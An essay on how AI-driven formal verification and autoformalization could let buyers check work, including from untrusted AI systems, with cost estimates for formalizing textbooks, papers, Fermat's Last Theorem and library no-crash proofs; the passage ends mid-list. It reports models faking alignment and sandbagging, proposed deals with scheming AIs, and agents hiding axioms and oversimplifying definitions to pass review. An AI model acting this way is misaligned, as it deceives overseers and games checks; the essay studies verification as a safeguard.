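# Will AI Make More Work Cheap to Verify? Forecasts for Autoformalization and Formal Methods

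## What makes a piece of work cheap enough to check that it can be paid for on delivery?

Formal methods are techniques for stating in an exact language what a program, circuit or theorem must satisfy, and for proving that it does in steps a computer can check. The first programs that could prove theorems appeared in the 1950s, but for most of the time since, formal methods have cost too much for ordinary use. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Hillel Wayne describes a Microsoft project that took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of proved code, or about four lines a day. AI is now changing the cost. Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* in autumn 2026 that the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI and several start-ups hope to verify the world's software with AI. If they succeed, work that takes experts years might take hours or days.

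Cheaper proofs would mean fewer bugs. They would also change who can sell work to whom, because a buyer who can check a piece of work doesn't need to trust its maker. That matters most when the maker is an AI system whose aims nobody knows. A contribution is anything such a system delivers, whether a proof, a program, a design or a research finding. The verifiable set consists of the contributions that a buyer can check so cheaply and reliably that paying on delivery is safe, whoever produced them. How far AI can enlarge this set depends on what qualifies a contribution for it.

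### A seller with unknown motives

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) starts from the problem that developers train an AI system but cannot directly observe its aims. Researchers have caught leading models pretending to share their trainers' goals and deliberately doing badly on tests. Asking such a system whether it is trustworthy does not help, because a trustworthy system and a treacherous one would both say yes.

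In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed making deals with AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a real chance of taking control. Such a system has few good options, so it might accept. The developer would donate money to a foundation that acts on the system's behalf, and in return the system would help make its more dangerous successors safe. It could admit its misalignment, report security holes, stop sabotaging safety research or give honest strategic advice.

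A model's confession to scheming is a poor thing to pay for because it may be false. Redwood Research itself expects that some models might come forward because they had read about such deals in their training data, even though they had no scheme to confess. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) raises a worse possibility, that a model that hears of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence of past scheming may conclude that scheming is profitable if it keeps the evidence. An admission alone wouldn't convince sceptics anyway. A commenter under *Making deals with early schemers* on LessWrong suggested paying something for the admission and more for compelling evidence.

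An engineer can, by contrast, check a reported security hole by trying to exploit it. Its value is the same whether the system reported it out of goodwill, for the money or to win trust for later. The system may still be hiding a second hole. Bergemann and colleagues base their model on this asymmetry, in which an agent can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose but cannot fake one. Similarly, a system can withhold a correct proof but cannot forge one. The buyer learns almost nothing from a missing proof, because the system may have been unable to find one or unwilling to hand it over.

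Much of what Redwood Research would like to buy is further from this ideal. Nobody can tell from reading a month of research whether the system held anything back. The proposed remedy is to keep most of the money in escrow until humans have better tools for judging the work, which requires the system to be patient and have some trust that it will be paid. A 2026 follow-up, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, sorts the goods by whether a buyer can verify them at once or only in retrospect. It warns that developers might need months or years to judge some research on AI alignment, and it favours deals that the parties can verifiably complete in the near term. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer a sure, modest payment to a gamble, so that developers could afford to pay them not to rebel, though such restraint is about the hardest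 good to verify.

It is unclear whether money influences AI systems. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it disliked, and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal over 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to bring its dissent directly to Fish did. This uncertainty matters less to a buyer who pays on delivery, because the buyer owes nothing if the offer has no effect and no work arrives.

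The contracts that economists usually study depend more on assumptions about the agent's motives. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximising its payment minus its costs, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives the example of paying an AI agent by results such as profit or audience engagement. An agent with other aims could deliver the profit and also do damage that the profit figure doesn't reflect. Payment on delivery requires no theory of the agent's aims if the check covers everything the buyer cares about, but that condition is hard to meet for most work.

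### Easy to check, hard to do

Someone who factors 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order succeeds at the twenty-third, which is 83. Anyone told that the answer is 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens as the numbers grow. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, and broke a record that had stood since February 2020. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) gives the larger factor, and any reader with a computer can confirm that it divides RSA-260 exactly. Because the buyer ordered only correct factors, an answer that passes this check has no hidden flaws.

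Some buyers already pay on delivery for work that is easy to check. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288, tripled if the winner gave it to charity, for finding the inputs that produced five published hashes. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so Valsorda can check a claim by hashing the submitted inputs and comparing the results with the published hashes. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, reported that a group had used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser and had claimed a $250,000 bounty. The buyer can test such an attack by running it, regardless of ChatGPT's motives.

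The AI researcher Jason Wei describes a range of such cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims are much easier to make than to test. Recommending a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it helps would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. A buyer with an answer key, or with tests that cover a program's behaviour well, can check in seconds what would otherwise need a careful reading.

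Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, because AI systems learn fastest on tasks where a computer can score many attempts quickly and accurately. If Wei is right, there will be enough capable sellers of easily verified work.

Quickly trying out software is a fine check when the buyer trusts the seller, as with a colleague, but close to useless against a saboteur. Wei observes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Clicking around can show a layperson that the photos load, but it can't show anyone that the site doesn't also copy private messages to a stranger.

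A strategy memo is even harder to check. If an AI system advises a company to enter the Brazilian market, a reader can slowly look up the memo's facts, but can't check in the same way how rivals will respond or whether the memo left out a better option. Even the eventual result is weak evidence of whether the advice was good, because it depends partly on luck. Reviewing the memo properly means redoing most of the analysis.

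The errors in such work can also be hard to spot. In *Three Tips We Learnt from Benchmarking Claude as a Quant Analyst*, Seth Caldwell tested AI coding agents as analysts for Nesta, a British innovation charity, and found them extremely good at closed, well-defined tasks. But when the reporting method behind some data had changed, the agents often confidently produced clean-looking datasets that were wrong, and they did better only when the instructions spelled out the change. An analyst who didn't already know about the change could easily have missed the error. The agents' errors were presumably unintentional, but a seller could produce the same dataset to mislead a buyer.

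### From a request to a checked proof

Software is harder to check than the factored number but easier than the memo, and formal methods can make parts of it easier still. Suppose a buyer wants software that sorts a list of whole numbers. "Sorted" is too vague for a machine to check, so the buyer needs a specification, which states exactly, in a formal language, what the work must satisfy. Wayne's specification is that for any two positions *i* and *j* in the list, if *i* < *j*, then the number at *i* is no greater than the number at *j*.

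Testing could cover a few thousand lists. But ten 32-bit numbers can form about 2 × 10^96 different lists, and a saboteur needs the program to fail on only one of them. A proof covers every list. If the program builds its output by inserting one number at a time, the proof is by induction. The output starts as an empty list, which is sorted. Inserting a new number into a sorted list, after everything smaller and before everything larger, leaves it sorted. So the final output is sorted, however long the list.

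A mathematician would accept that argument at once. A formal proof is the same argument written out so fully that a program can check every step, including why induction is valid and why *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c* together give *a* ≤ *c*. People write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A small part of this software, the kernel, decides whether to accept a proof by applying fixed rules to each step, so it doesn't matter how clever or devious the process that found the proof was.

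Formal verification means proving in this way that a program or hardware design meets its specification on every input the specification covers. Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate informal mathematics or requirements into formal statements and proofs. In the example, an AI would translate the words "sort this list" into the statement about *i* and *j*, and the induction argument into a proof the kernel can check.

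Lean already has nearly everything needed to pay for proofs on delivery, except a way to handle the payment. Its reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be designed to trick the user or attack the user's computer, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. The buyer writes a challenge file that states the theorem, leaves the proof blank, and lists the axioms, or basic assumptions, that a proof may use. The seller supplies a solution file. Comparator builds the seller's file in a sealed-off part of the machine, checks the finished proof with Lean's kernel, and confirms that it proves the buyer's theorem and not an easier one.

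### What acceptance costs

A checked proof is still no bargain if getting to it costs more than the work is worth. A buyer should accept proved work when

S + P + V + qL

is smaller than the value of the work to the buyer, and also smaller than the cost of having experts review it instead. S is the cost of writing the specification and validating it, which means making sure that it captures what the buyer wanted. P is the cost of producing the proof, which the buyer pays for through the price even if the seller does the proving. V is the cost of running the checker. The last term is the expected loss from bad work that gets through: q is the chance that accepted work still fails the buyer, and L is what the failure costs. To keep the comparison fair, the cost of expert review should include the losses from whatever the experts miss.

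Wayne argues that full proof was long a waste of money for most of the software industry, because tests, types and careful review can make a program 99% correct far more cheaply than proof can make it 100% correct. This argument holds if the programmers are honest. But ordinary tests are much weaker against a producer who can guess what they cover, so adequate review costs more when the buyer doesn't trust the producer.

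q is also higher when the producer can't be trusted. An honest producer makes mistakes without regard to where the specification is weak, so most of them show up as steps that can't be proved. A dishonest producer can look for a weakness in the specification and put the failure there. For example, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets the sorting specification above, though no honest programmer would deliver it.

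Suppose, for illustration, that one specification in five has a gap that a producer could use. If honest mistakes fall into such a gap one time in twenty, q is 1/5 × 1/20, or 1%. If a strategic producer finds and uses the gap half the time, q is 10%, with the same specification and checker. L may rise too, because the producer can wait until failure would do the most harm.

The formula also limits how much cheaper proofs can save. The total is T = S + P + V + qL, and P is a fraction *f* of it, so P = *f*T. If proofs become free and nothing else changes, the buyer still pays (1 − *f*)T. This shrinks the total by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), and any proof that costs something saves less. The same arithmetic is known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took.

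Suppose a contribution has S = 20, P = 75, V = 1 and qL = 4, in any unit of money. These numbers are also invented. The total is 100 and *f* is 0.75, so free proofs would divide the total by four, to 25. A tenfold fall in P achieves most of that saving, bringing the total to 32.5. Better provers can save little after that, because 25 of the remaining 32.5 is for costs other than proofs, including 20 for the specification. The table adds two variations. In one, the producer is strategic, with L = 400 and q at 10% instead of 1%. In the other, ten deliveries share one specification, which is the kind of preparation Wei has in mind.

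| Invented case | S | P | V | qL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof at the old price | 20 | 75 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Proof free | 20 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Proof free, strategic producer | 20 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 61 |
| Proof free, specification shared by ten deliveries | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

If the work is worth 200 and expert review costs 60, the buyer hires reviewers in the first case and takes the proof in the second. With the strategic producer, the proof costs 61, so the buyer hires reviewers again unless the same distrust has also made review more expensive. A fourfold saving may therefore make many more contributions verifiable or hardly any, depending on how often the most a buyer would pay for a proof lies between the old total and the new one.

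*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a gloomier forecast. It expects the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check to keep widening, because the cost of producing work collapses while the need for human time keeps the cost of verification up. Formal proof splits that cost of verification in two. Running the checker takes no human judgement, so V can fall along with the price of computing. Deciding what to ask for still takes a person, or an AI system that the buyer has to trust, and Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. The bottleneck they describe therefore remains, but in S and q.

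That matters more in some fields than in others. For a famous conjecture, mathematicians agreed on the statement long ago, so P is nearly all of the cost and *f* is close to 1. The rules of a payroll system are scattered over contracts, tax codes and the memories of the staff, so *f* might be a third, and free proofs would cut the total cost by at most a third.

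## How cheap has it become to put mathematics into machine-checkable form?

Proving a result is usually most of the work of verifying it in mathematics, so making proofs easier to produce should expand what can be verified there before it does in other fields. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize one theorem of the Fields medallist Peter Scholze by hand, took a community of mathematicians about eighteen months, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that a language model could translate about a quarter of a set of competition problems perfectly into the proof assistant Isabelle. That model translated single statements, whereas the systems of 2026 formalize much or all of the content of whole textbooks, with checked proofs.

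### From a textbook to a checked library

Prove2Me is a platform where anyone with an AI agent can help formalize mathematics in Lean. Meta has built two systems that formalize textbooks in Lean using its own agents. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes the first, and *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel et al., 2026) describes its successor, AutoformBot. All three follow much the same steps.

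The definitions and theorem statements come first. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. Huang proved that any set containing more than half of the 2^*n* corners of an *n*-dimensional cube includes a corner with at least √*n* neighbours in the set. On Prove2Me, a human "captain" proposes a theorem like this as a mission. The captain's agent drafts the definitions, the theorem and the main lemmas in Lean, and the captain must confirm each statement individually before the platform publishes it. After that nobody can change it. Each statement ends in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

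Meta's systems plan without a lead agent. In the earlier one, "sketcher" agents each took about a chapter and wrote out its statements, with placeholders for the proofs. Another system, *M2F*, freezes the statements at this point so that an agent stuck on a proof can't quietly change the theorem.

The next step is to record which statements depend on which. Huang's argument uses a matrix with one row and one column for each of the *N* = 2^*n* corners. Its entries are 1 or −1 for neighbouring corners and 0 everywhere else. It rests on three lemmas:

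- With the right choice of signs, half of the matrix's eigenvalues (numbers that measure how strongly it stretches space in certain directions) are √*n* and half are −√*n*.
- If someone keeps only the rows and columns of *m* picked corners, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the (*N* − *m* + 1)-th largest of the original. This follows from Cauchy's interlace theorem.
- Some picked corner has at least as many picked neighbours as the smaller matrix's largest eigenvalue.

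Picking just over half of the corners means *m* = *N*/2 + 1. The (*N* − *m* + 1)-th largest eigenvalue is then the (*N*/2)-th, which is √*n*, and the theorem follows.

An agent can submit that last bit of reasoning as a proof-sketch, which is a complete Lean proof of the theorem that imports the lemmas whether or not anyone has proved them. Lean can check the sketch immediately. Each lemma then becomes a separate job, and the platform marks the theorem as proved once agents have proved every lemma. Lemmas can have their own sketches, so a large mission grows into a graph with the main theorem at the top. Agents can also submit disproofs. In the Sensitivity mission, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that a second agent proved false. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch. In AutoformBot, an agent called the orchestrator builds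 the graph from the book itself, makes each definition and theorem a task, and revises the graph as work proceeds.

The graph allows many agents to work at once. AutoformBot assigns any task whose prerequisites are finished, and it can have several agents compete to finish the same task. Rammal and colleagues tried this on combinatorics lecture notes with 39 target statements. After four hours, the system had finished about 62–68% of the targets with three or five agents per task, compared with 44% with one.

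Each agent writes Lean code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. M2F keeps an edit only if Lean's checks show an improvement. When an AutoformBot agent fails at a task, another agent writes up the lessons, and the next agent must read them before starting. On a fixed budget, the full AutoformBot system finished 77% of the targets, compared with 57% without these lessons and 51% without the agent that compares finished statements with the book. The choice of model mattered even more. On a larger budget, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 92% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%.

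Finally, the system merges the finished work into a shared library. In Meta's earlier system, two reviewing agents, one for the mathematics and one for the code, had to approve each addition before it joined a single queue. By the time an addition reached the front, it often no longer fitted the library. AutoformBot tests the queued additions in batches and splits any batch that fails until it finds the addition that caused the failure. Prove2Me mostly avoids the problem by storing statements separately from proofs and never changing the statements, so a new proof can't break anyone else's work.

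The agents in these systems sometimes cheat, even though nobody gave them a reason to. Rammal and colleagues found them hiding axioms deep in the code and replacing difficult objects, such as manifolds, with oversimplified ones. When review became stricter, the agents hid the axioms better. Comparator would catch an extra axiom, but a wrong definition would still pass the kernel's check.

### The price of a textbook

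The cheapest project was also the simplest. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) used a single coding agent, running mostly on ChatGPT 5.2, to formalize James Munkres's textbook *Topology* in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant. A script sent the agent the same instructions whenever it was inactive for a minute, which happened between one and two thousand times. From 22 December 2025 to 4 January 2026, the agent wrote about 130,000 lines, including proofs of several famous theorems, but it did not finish the book. Urban puts the cost at about $100, or half a month of a $200 monthly subscription. He found that the work would have cost much more at metered prices, where the customer pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes.

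A system built by Gloeckle and colleagues formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics in one week, including all 340 target definitions and theorems. It launched about 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents, of which some 3,300 produced work that made it into the library. The work cost about $100,000 at metered prices, or about $200 per page and $300 per target.

Most of that money paid for rereading. An agent's conversation grows with every turn, and the model has to read all of it again each time. If every turn adds *m* tokens, an agent that takes *T* turns reads *m*(1 + 2 + … + *T*) = *mT*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens in total. The agents averaged about 55 turns, so each token was read about 28 times. In all, they read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million, which would cost $430,000 at full price. AI companies charge about a tenth as much for text the model has recently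 read. With that discount, Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the total at $100,000, including $14,000 for writing. They had to estimate it because their logs didn't record the discounts.

About half of the reading was by agents that crashed or stopped when the researchers restarted the system. Gloeckle and colleagues think better organisation alone could make such a project three to ten times cheaper. Even at $100,000, they judge that it costs no more than the salaries of a human team.

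AutoformBot worked on 26 textbooks and sets of lecture notes for about a week each. The resulting library, Atlas, contains 2,855 of the 4,007 target statements, or 71%. AutoformBot didn't finish any of the books, because Rammal and colleagues stopped each run when further progress became very expensive. They published token counts but no price. At $5 per million input tokens, the rate implied by the earlier project's bill, the total would be about $920,000, or roughly $220 per page and $320 per formalized statement. The price per page would then be almost the same as in the earlier project. Rammal and colleagues also concede that experts still write better Lean.

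Costs varied widely around these averages. At the same assumed rate, a statement cost about $17 in the real analysis course and about $3,100 in the course on representations of Lie groups. AutoformBot formalized 99% of the first course and 40% of the second. Harder mathematics accounts for some of this difference, but the amount of existing groundwork probably matters too. Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, already covers most undergraduate analysis, and Rammal and colleagues say that the statements their agents failed on often needed groundwork that neither Mathlib nor the book provided.

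The start-up Axiom has formalized a much longer text, the Stacks Project, a collaborative reference work on algebraic geometry that runs to more than 7,000 pages. At $200 per page, formalizing a text of that length would cost at least $1.4 million.

Prove2Me's users appear to have paid much less. In the summer of 2026, six agents on two subscriptions completed a mission on the textbook *Bandit Algorithms* in 13 days. They wrote 151,000 lines, more than Gloeckle's 30,000 agents did, and Chen and colleagues price the work at $400. They warn that that figure can't be compared with a metered bill, and that they can't tell how much of the saving came from the platform and how much from newer models.

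### Research papers and the edge of the library

A buyer is more likely to want a new result formalized than a textbook, and new results often use concepts that no formal library contains. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, measured the cost of formalizing such results. Their system, Theo, finds a paper's main theorem and lists the concepts missing from Mathlib. It defines each concept and tests the definition by trying to prove well-known facts about it, much as a programmer tests a function on inputs with known answers. If the facts cannot be proved from the definition, the definition is probably wrong. Theo formalizes the theorem and its proof only after this testing.

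The researchers tried it on seven papers, five from a leading conference in theoretical computer science and two from OpenAI. At metered prices, each paper would have cost between $438 and $4,527 to formalize, with a median of about $1,700 and a total of $13,681. The researchers paid about $1,200 in subscriptions, less than a tenth of that total. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which price is closer to the real cost of computing, because subscriptions may be sold at a loss and metered prices may include a large profit.

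These prices cover each paper's main theorems, but usually not all the results they depend on. Theo may assume a result cited in the paper as an axiom, just as a referee takes cited theorems on trust. Two of the seven proofs needed no such axioms. The cheapest, a proof that every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover, needed three. It shows that the conjecture follows from three classical theorems, which is enough for anyone who accepts those theorems and has checked that the axioms state them correctly. The prices also exclude the time of the human experts who compared the formal statements with the papers.

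In a $688 run on a combinatorics paper, Theo could not prove a bound that the paper's main theorems relied on. Referees had accepted the paper, but Theo found that a lemma used in the published proof was false and produced a counterexample that a computer could check. The theorems may still be true, but the proof doesn't work as written. A buyer who had agreed to pay only for a complete formal proof would have owed nothing.

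### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest project with a published token count is Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to formalize it in 2024, with funding for five years. Anthropic reports that Claude completed the formalization in 11 days in August 2026, with dozens of agents working in parallel. Humans occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

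The early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, where the graph showed each agent what to try next and plain-language descriptions made earlier results easier to find. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

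The final proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* uses about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. It includes 106 files adapted from earlier human projects. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false statements early. The agents were poor judges of their own speed. The paper's timeline shows that on the fifth morning they allowed one to three more weeks for a theorem of Barry Mazur's that the argument needs, and they finished it that evening.

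Anthropic did not publish the cost, but it said the agents wrote about six billion tokens. The total cost per million tokens written was about $180 in Gloeckle's project and about $275 for the seven research papers. At those rates, formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem would have cost between $1.1 million and $1.7 million. This is a rough guess, because Anthropic used an internal model whose running costs are unknown. The company also ran a much smaller experiment, in which agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

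### Why lines of code are a bad measure

The Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis proof, which AI helped to find in November 2026, has about 17 million lines, about a third more than the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Line counts are a poor guide to how much mathematics a proof contains or how much it cost to formalize. About 2.5 million of the Fermat lines are automatically generated boilerplate, and two systems that formalize the same theorem can produce very different amounts of code.

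The best evidence comes from Munkres's textbook, because Urban and three colleagues later had AI agents formalize it again in Isabelle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents finished all 39 sections on general topology in 24 working days. They wrote 85,000 lines, far fewer than there are in Urban's unfinished Megalodon version. The proof of the Tietze extension theorem, for example, takes 10,369 lines in Megalodon and 324 in Isabelle.

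Part of this difference is waste. The textbook's proof adds up an infinite series of functions, but Urban's agent hadn't yet formalized the theory of such series, so it worked out the first twelve terms one by one and wrote about 6,000 lines that the final proof didn't need. Another part comes from how the lines are counted. The Isabelle agents put most of the work into helper lemmas outside the main proof, and the whole section containing the theorem runs to 3,597 lines. The rest is because Isabelle's library already had much of the analysis that Megalodon lacked. A human-written Isabelle proof of a related result, the Urysohn metrization theorem, uses that library more fully and takes 275 lines, compared with 1,196 for the AI's Isabelle version and 2,174 in Megalodon.

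So a high line count may mean that the theorem was deep, that the library lacked results the proof needed, or that the agent wrote a longer proof than necessary. Paying an AI system by the line would reward needless length. Counting theorems is only a little better, because agents can split a proof into as many lemmas as they like. Of the 806 results in the Isabelle version, 611 are helper lemmas. It is most useful to count statements that somebody chose in advance, such as Gloeckle's 340 targets.

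### What a buyer of mathematics can now afford

The table compares costs at metered prices. The figures marked "estimate" are the ones worked out above from token counts.

| Piece of mathematics | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A statement from a real analysis course (Rammal and colleagues) | $17 (estimate) |
| A problem from the Putnam student competition (Soltani Moakhar and colleagues) | $29 |
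| A target from a graduate combinatorics textbook (Gloeckle and colleagues) | $300 |
| The main theorems of a research paper (Soltani Moakhar and colleagues) | $438–$4,527 |
| A statement about representations of Lie groups (Rammal and colleagues) | $3,100 (estimate) |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | $1.1–1.7 million (estimate) |

The safest proof to buy is one whose statement uses only definitions already in a trusted library. Fermat's Last Theorem is the extreme case. In 1908 a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof attracted 621 wrong ones in the first year, and people had to find the mistakes. Today a sponsor could post the one-line statement from Mathlib and pay for any proof that the checker accepts. Anthropic confirmed with Comparator that Claude had proved exactly this statement, using only Lean's three standard axioms. The sponsor wouldn't have to read any of the proof's 13 million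 lines. Checking can also be very fast, as when Urban's laptop checked almost 170,000 lines in 32 seconds.

Most new research is harder to buy this way, but doing so is now feasible. A proof for $2,000 is cheap compared with the cost of the weeks an expert may need to check a difficult paper. But the buyer must also read any new definitions and any axioms the seller has added, since a dishonest seller would hide a trick there. This may mean reading a page or two for a self-contained result in combinatorics, but it could mean checking dozens of interdependent definitions in a field that Mathlib barely covers.

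As formal libraries grow, both kinds of cost should fall. If formalization costs *c* per page, then fully formalizing an *n*-page paper that relies on *m* pages of unformalized earlier mathematics costs about *c*(*n* + *m*). At $200 per page, a 30-page paper that needs 300 pages of missing background costs $66,000. The next 30-page paper that uses the same background costs $6,000. Theo's axioms postpone the cost of formalizing the background. If someone later formalizes a cited result, the formal theorem can replace the axiom, provided that the two statements match.

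Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks would cover the background for most modern research. Formalizing them at $100,000 each would cost $100 million to $1 billion, or $10 million to $100 million with the tenfold saving they consider possible. Everyone who later pays for formalization would benefit from this work.

These savings depend on whether people and agents can reuse the code, and much of it isn't ready to be reused. AutoformBot formalized each of its 26 books separately, and *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) observes that many such projects set out to test AI models rather than build a coherent library. The agents in Gloeckle's project defined the same type of object three times in different chapters. They also wrote two conflicting definitions of one operation, both wrong at first. The Isabelle version of Munkres uses its own notion of a topological space,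 which is incompatible with the standard one. Anthropic admits that its Fermat proof is not in a form that Mathlib would accept, although Buzzard considers autoformalized results robust enough to build on.

Prove2Me tries to encourage reuse by letting anyone import a single theorem without the project around it, and by crediting contributors when others build on their statements. If this works, buyers will save both on proofs and on checking that a theorem says what they meant, because a definition that hundreds of people have used and tested needs much less scrutiny than one that a seller wrote last week.

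## How much cheaper has it become to prove software correct?

The standard example of how much work it used to take to prove software correct is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs from interfering with one another. By 2009, seL4's developers had proved in Isabelle that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. According to the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann in *Prediction* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. With 220 working days in a year, that is about half a day of expert work and 23 lines of proof for every line of C. If a person-year costs $200,000, each line of C cost about $460 to verify.

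Adam Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026) cites the seL4 team's finding that proving the kernel correct took about ten times as long as designing and implementing it. *lf-lean*, by the formal verification company Theorem, gives a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year across landmark projects, compared with 435 for seL4. Even at the median rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 390 person-years.

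So people mostly verified small programs whose failure would do serious damage, such as kernels, cryptographic code and compilers. (The proofs for the verified C compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).) Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that, cost aside, some kinds of software have no verification tools, and users may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

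Engineers tried to automate proofs before language models existed. In tools such as Dafny, F* and Verus, the programmer writes specifications and hints into the code, and an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, tries to complete the proof. Langley finds that this works for simple cases, but that on a slightly awkward one the solver can run for hours with no sign of whether it will finish. A language model can instead read the error message and try another argument, though at first it needed a lot of help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes Anthropic's coding agent completing complex proof steps on a subscription of $20 to $100 a month, with an expert guiding it.

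### From random tests to proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a much bigger attempt. In a few weeks, Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove that parts of 123 open-source libraries cannot crash under certain conditions. They did not have to invent a specification for each library, because the libraries already had fuzz tests.

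A fuzz test is a short program that passes the bytes it receives to one part of a library, such as an image decoder. Another program, the fuzzer, feeds the test huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and reports any that cause a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. A fuzz test can also contain assertions, such as a check that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original. If an assertion fails, the program stops.

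Whoever writes a fuzz test hopes that no input will crash it, but a fuzzer can only try some of them. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a property of the compiled program. If *P* is that program, the property is roughly this:

For every input *b* smaller than 64 MB, *P* exits normally when it runs on *b*.

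Exiting normally means exiting without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error, such as writing to memory outside the space set aside for the data. There are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs of this size.

Anthropic needed a mathematical model of the machine to define "runs on *b*" exactly. The model covers RISC-V, an open processor design, and how Linux responds to the program's requests. The proofs are about the compiled instructions rather than the source code, so a crash introduced by the compiler would prevent a proof just as a programmer's mistake would.

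Loops are usually the hard part of such a proof. Suppose a decompressor writes bytes into a buffer and keeps a count, *r*, of the room left. The prover has to find a fact that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass, such as "*r* is exactly the number of free bytes". If the program writes a byte only when *r* is greater than zero and then subtracts one, the fact stays true and no write can fall outside the buffer. Now suppose one branch subtracts one without checking *r* first. An unsigned counter can't hold −1, so on a 64-bit machine 0 − 1 comes out as 2^64 − 1, and the program behaves as if it had almost unlimited room. The proof fails at that subtraction, even if only rare inputs lead to it.

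Claude found a similar bug in decompression code. It found hundreds of bugs in all, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the project. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which helps explain why years of fuzzing had missed it. Others included a flaw in the widely used XML parser libexpat and an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of file operations. Claude patched bugs that prevented a proof, then proved the patched program correct.

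Claude eventually produced proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points, all checked by Rocq's kernel. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 per entry point. That is nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof, for a much weaker property. Some of this length comes from working with machine instructions, since one line of C may correspond to several of them.

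The 239 are the successes, but Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. It is releasing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, and some components that the proofs rely on. Anyone can therefore run the checker on those proofs and try other AI systems on the targets Claude could not prove.

### What a user of these libraries may conclude

Take a developer whose app uses one of the 123 libraries to open pictures. The guarantee that the app won't crash while doing so holds if all of the following are true:

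- The app calls the library in the same way as one of the proved fuzz tests.
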